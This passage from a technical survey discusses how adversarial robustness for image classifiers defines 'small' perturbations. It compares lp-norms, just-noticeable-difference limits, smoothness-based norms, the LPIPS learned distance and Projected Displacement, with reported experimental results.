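Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x. A classifier can be robust throughout a ball around x with radius smaller than ε*(x) and still misclassify images outside the ball whose true class is unchanged. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that gives the same prediction throughout the ball must misclassify some image in it.

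They tested this on 100 MNIST digits. For each digit, they searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar changes, and then moved the digit towards that image within an l∞ limit. They also made some examples by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new class.

| l∞ radius | Automatic search | Made by hand |
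|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Some perturbations within the radius of about 0.3 that Fawzi and colleagues considered fair for these digits therefore already change the class. One network was certified to give a correct and constant answer within radius 0.4 for 87% of test digits. On the altered digits at that radius, it agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof that its answers stayed constant was sound, but the alterations had changed which digit people saw.

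Tramèr and colleagues also prove, more generally, that building a distance aligned with the true classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a distance, a classifier could label each new image correctly by comparing it with one known example per class.

Adversarial robustness requires much less of a norm than alignment with the classes. Consider uniform grey squares that count as "dark" from 0 to 0.4 and "bright" from 0.6 to 1, with no squares in between. The dark square at 0.4 is closer to the bright square at 0.6 than to the black square at 0, so brightness difference is not aligned with the classes. Yet changing a square's brightness by at most 0.1 never changes its class. A norm can therefore still set a useful limit on small changes, even though the theorem rules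 out a perfect general measure of similarity.

### Limits that depend on the image

One way to account for masking is to compute a separate limit for each pixel from the original image. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, use a just-noticeable-difference map, a tool from image compression that estimates how far each pixel can change before people notice. At each pixel,

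J = T + L − 0.3 · min(T, L),

where T is the masking from texture and L depends on the local brightness. T is large where directional filters find strong detail near edges, and zero in uniform areas.

The formula for L appears to contain a misprint. As printed, L falls from 17 grey levels on black to 0 at mid-grey, then jumps to 3 and rises to 6 on white. Adding 3 to the darker half removes the jump and gives 20 levels on black. With that correction, a pixel in a uniform mid-grey area can change by 3 levels, while one with the same local brightness and T = 20 can change by 22.1.

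For a fixed image x, these limits define a norm,

Nₓ(δ) = max |δᵢ| / Jᵢ(x),

provided every Jᵢ is positive. It accounts for masking but ignores how the changes are arranged. On a uniform image, the flat and checkerboard perturbations have the same size. Wang and colleagues also use a frequency version, which divides the image into blocks and limits each DCT coefficient according to contrast sensitivity and local masking. At comparable visual quality, they report that this version raised the average attack success rate by more than 10%. Their attacks multiply the map by a factor of at least 1, so the changes can exceed the estimated threshold.

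*Smooth Adversarial Examples* takes a different approach and makes the perturbation as smooth as the image beneath it. In this work, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) link nearby pixels i and j with a weight wᵢⱼ that is high when the pixels have similar colours. Smoothing a proposed perturbation z means finding the δ that minimises

(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ (δᵢ/√Dᵢ − δⱼ/√Dⱼ)² + (1 − α)‖δ − z‖₂²,

where Dᵢ is the sum of the weights at pixel i and α is between 0 and 1. The sum penalises different changes to similar neighbours. Across an edge the weight is low, so the perturbation can change abruptly there.

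Setting z to zero turns this expression into the square of a norm that depends on the image. Suppose each pixel is linked to its eight neighbours and α is 0.95. On a uniform image, the checkerboard perturbation is 4.5 times as large as the flat one. If the image is a high-contrast checkerboard, only diagonal neighbours have similar colours. The links between them do not penalise a checkerboard perturbation, so it is the same size as the flat one.

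Zhang and colleagues want perturbations to be hard to notice, yet their method discourages fine noise in smooth areas, where the simple visibility argument would allow more of it. They observe that such noise becomes conspicuous when magnified, and compare their approach to digital watermarking, which hides stronger signals in textures and along contours. Researchers who define "small" by visibility therefore disagree about whether a norm should treat fine noise as small.

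### Learned perceptual distances

Another option is to let a neural network judge similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS. At each position in each layer of an image classifier, this distance scales the activations to length 1 and divides them by the square root of the layer's area. Joining the results gives a vector φ(x), and the distance is

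d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Because φ is nonlinear, this distance depends on both images, not just on their difference. For a very small perturbation δ, it is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. LPIPS therefore behaves locally like a quadratic-form norm with matrix JᵀJ, but the matrix changes from image to image. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks uses this approximation at every step.

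A study tested LPIPS by showing people an original and an altered image for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and asking whether the two were the same. It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. When LPIPS used features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average distance for an attack correlated strongly with the share of "different" answers (r = 0.94). Even with features from an untrained network, LPIPS correlated with people's answers better than the l2-norm did.

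This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks types and strengths of attack as people do. But the correlation uses averages over many images, so it is weaker evidence about individual pairs. It also does not show that every image inside an LPIPS ball looks like the original, which matters because an attacker can search for the exceptions.

Training against LPIPS perturbations protected networks from several other attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best LPIPS-trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of five attacks (l∞, l2, JPEG, warping and recolouring), compared with 12.3% for training on l2 attacks and 0.5% for training on l∞ attacks. But the LPIPS-trained network was not robust to LPIPS attacks, the strongest of which reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

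Learned distances are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with cases where people and the metrics rank the same one of two images as closer to a reference image. Imperceptible changes often reversed the metrics' ranking but not people's. If a threat model uses such a metric, an attacker may be able to make a visible change that the metric scores as small.

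### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, use training images instead of a learned distance. Their measure, Projected Displacement, calls a direction unsafe at x if moving far enough along it reaches an image of another class. In practice, they choose 50 representative training images x̃ from each other class, which gives 49,950 directions on ImageNet:

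u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

The threat of a perturbation is its largest movement in any of these directions, relative to half the distance to the representative:

PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(uᵀδ, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂).

For a fixed image, the threat obeys the triangle inequality and doubles when δ doubles. But it isn't a norm, because δ and −δ can have different threats and many nonzero perturbations have a threat of zero. The set of permitted perturbations is convex because each representative imposes one linear constraint.

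Rearranging the formula shows that the threat is at most 1 exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x in l2 distance as it is to every representative. The method is meant to replace lp-norms, but it still relies on l2 distances between photographs.

Differences between photographs are mostly low-frequency, so a checkerboard has little threat under Projected Displacement as long as no pixel leaves the valid range. A uniform change in brightness has more. For example, if a representative is brighter than x by 0.3 on average and differs from it by 0.4 in root-mean-square terms, brightening x by about 68 grey levels has a threat of 1. Like a blur norm, Projected Displacement therefore rates fine noise as smaller than shading, although its aim is to preserve the class.

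It probably also allows removing the tennis ball, because a perturbation of l2 size 23.2 has a threat below 1 unless a representative lies within 46.4 of the original. For a 224 × 224 image, a distance of 46.4 is a root-mean-square difference of 0.12 per value, and unrelated photographs usually differ by more.

The ImageNet experiments did not test changes of this kind. Muthukumar and colleagues measured 150 harmless corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog at five severities, on 5,000 images. Their harmful changes replaced one whole photograph with another from a different class. On average, Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a learned distance adjusted to human judgements, separated most corruptions from these replacements, but the l∞-norm did not. Severe weather and changes of brightness or contrast had high threat under Projected Displacement, which fits its sensitivity to coarse changes.

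Individual cases were less clear. Four changes to one photograph of rose hips all had an l∞ size of 240/255, but the threat was 0.38 for a change of colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change of class. A threat threshold of 1 would exclude the motion blur, even though the fruit stays recognisable.

Muthukumar and colleagues also evaluated six defended ImageNet networks, limiting both the l∞-norm and the threat to 16/255. Adding the threat limit to the l∞ limit raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for the strongest network and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. They see this as a sign that the added limit removes unsafe changes. But the attack searched only under the l∞ limit and then projected the perturbation into the smaller set, which can weaken the attack considerably. They acknowledge that an attack adapted to both limits would probably reduce accuracy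 further.

### What norms offer in return

The strongest argument for norms is that people can analyse them completely. A norm ball is convex, so any weighted average of two permitted perturbations is also permitted. For many norms, attackers have simple formulas for the best step and defenders can calculate guarantees. The region within a given LPIPS distance is not convex, and Laidlaw and colleagues can only approximate the projection onto it.

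Mangal and colleagues add that norms remain useful for changes that no norm ball describes well. A norm can limit the parameters of a rotation, shift or warp, even though the rotated versions of an image do not form a ball in pixel space. This limits natural movements exactly, without also allowing the pixel differences they cause in one image to be added to unrelated images.

An attacker also can't fool a norm in the way they can fool a learned distance, because a fixed formula gives the norm's correct value for every perturbation. They can still exploit a badly chosen norm, for example by using a strong checkerboard under a blur norm. A defender can find such weaknesses in advance by calculating which patterns have a small norm for their amplitude, but there is no comparable way to list the weaknesses of a deep network.

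Norms that depend on the image keep part of this advantage. For a fixed original, the just-noticeable-difference limits and the image-guided quadratic form both give convex balls with known dual norms, and both account for masking. They seem to answer the objection about the underlying image better than a learned distance does, at least where guarantees matter. In deployment, they have the same problem as the per-image noise of Hong and colleagues. The classifier has to compute the limits from the altered image alone, so a guarantee has to cover changes in the limits as well as in the pixels.
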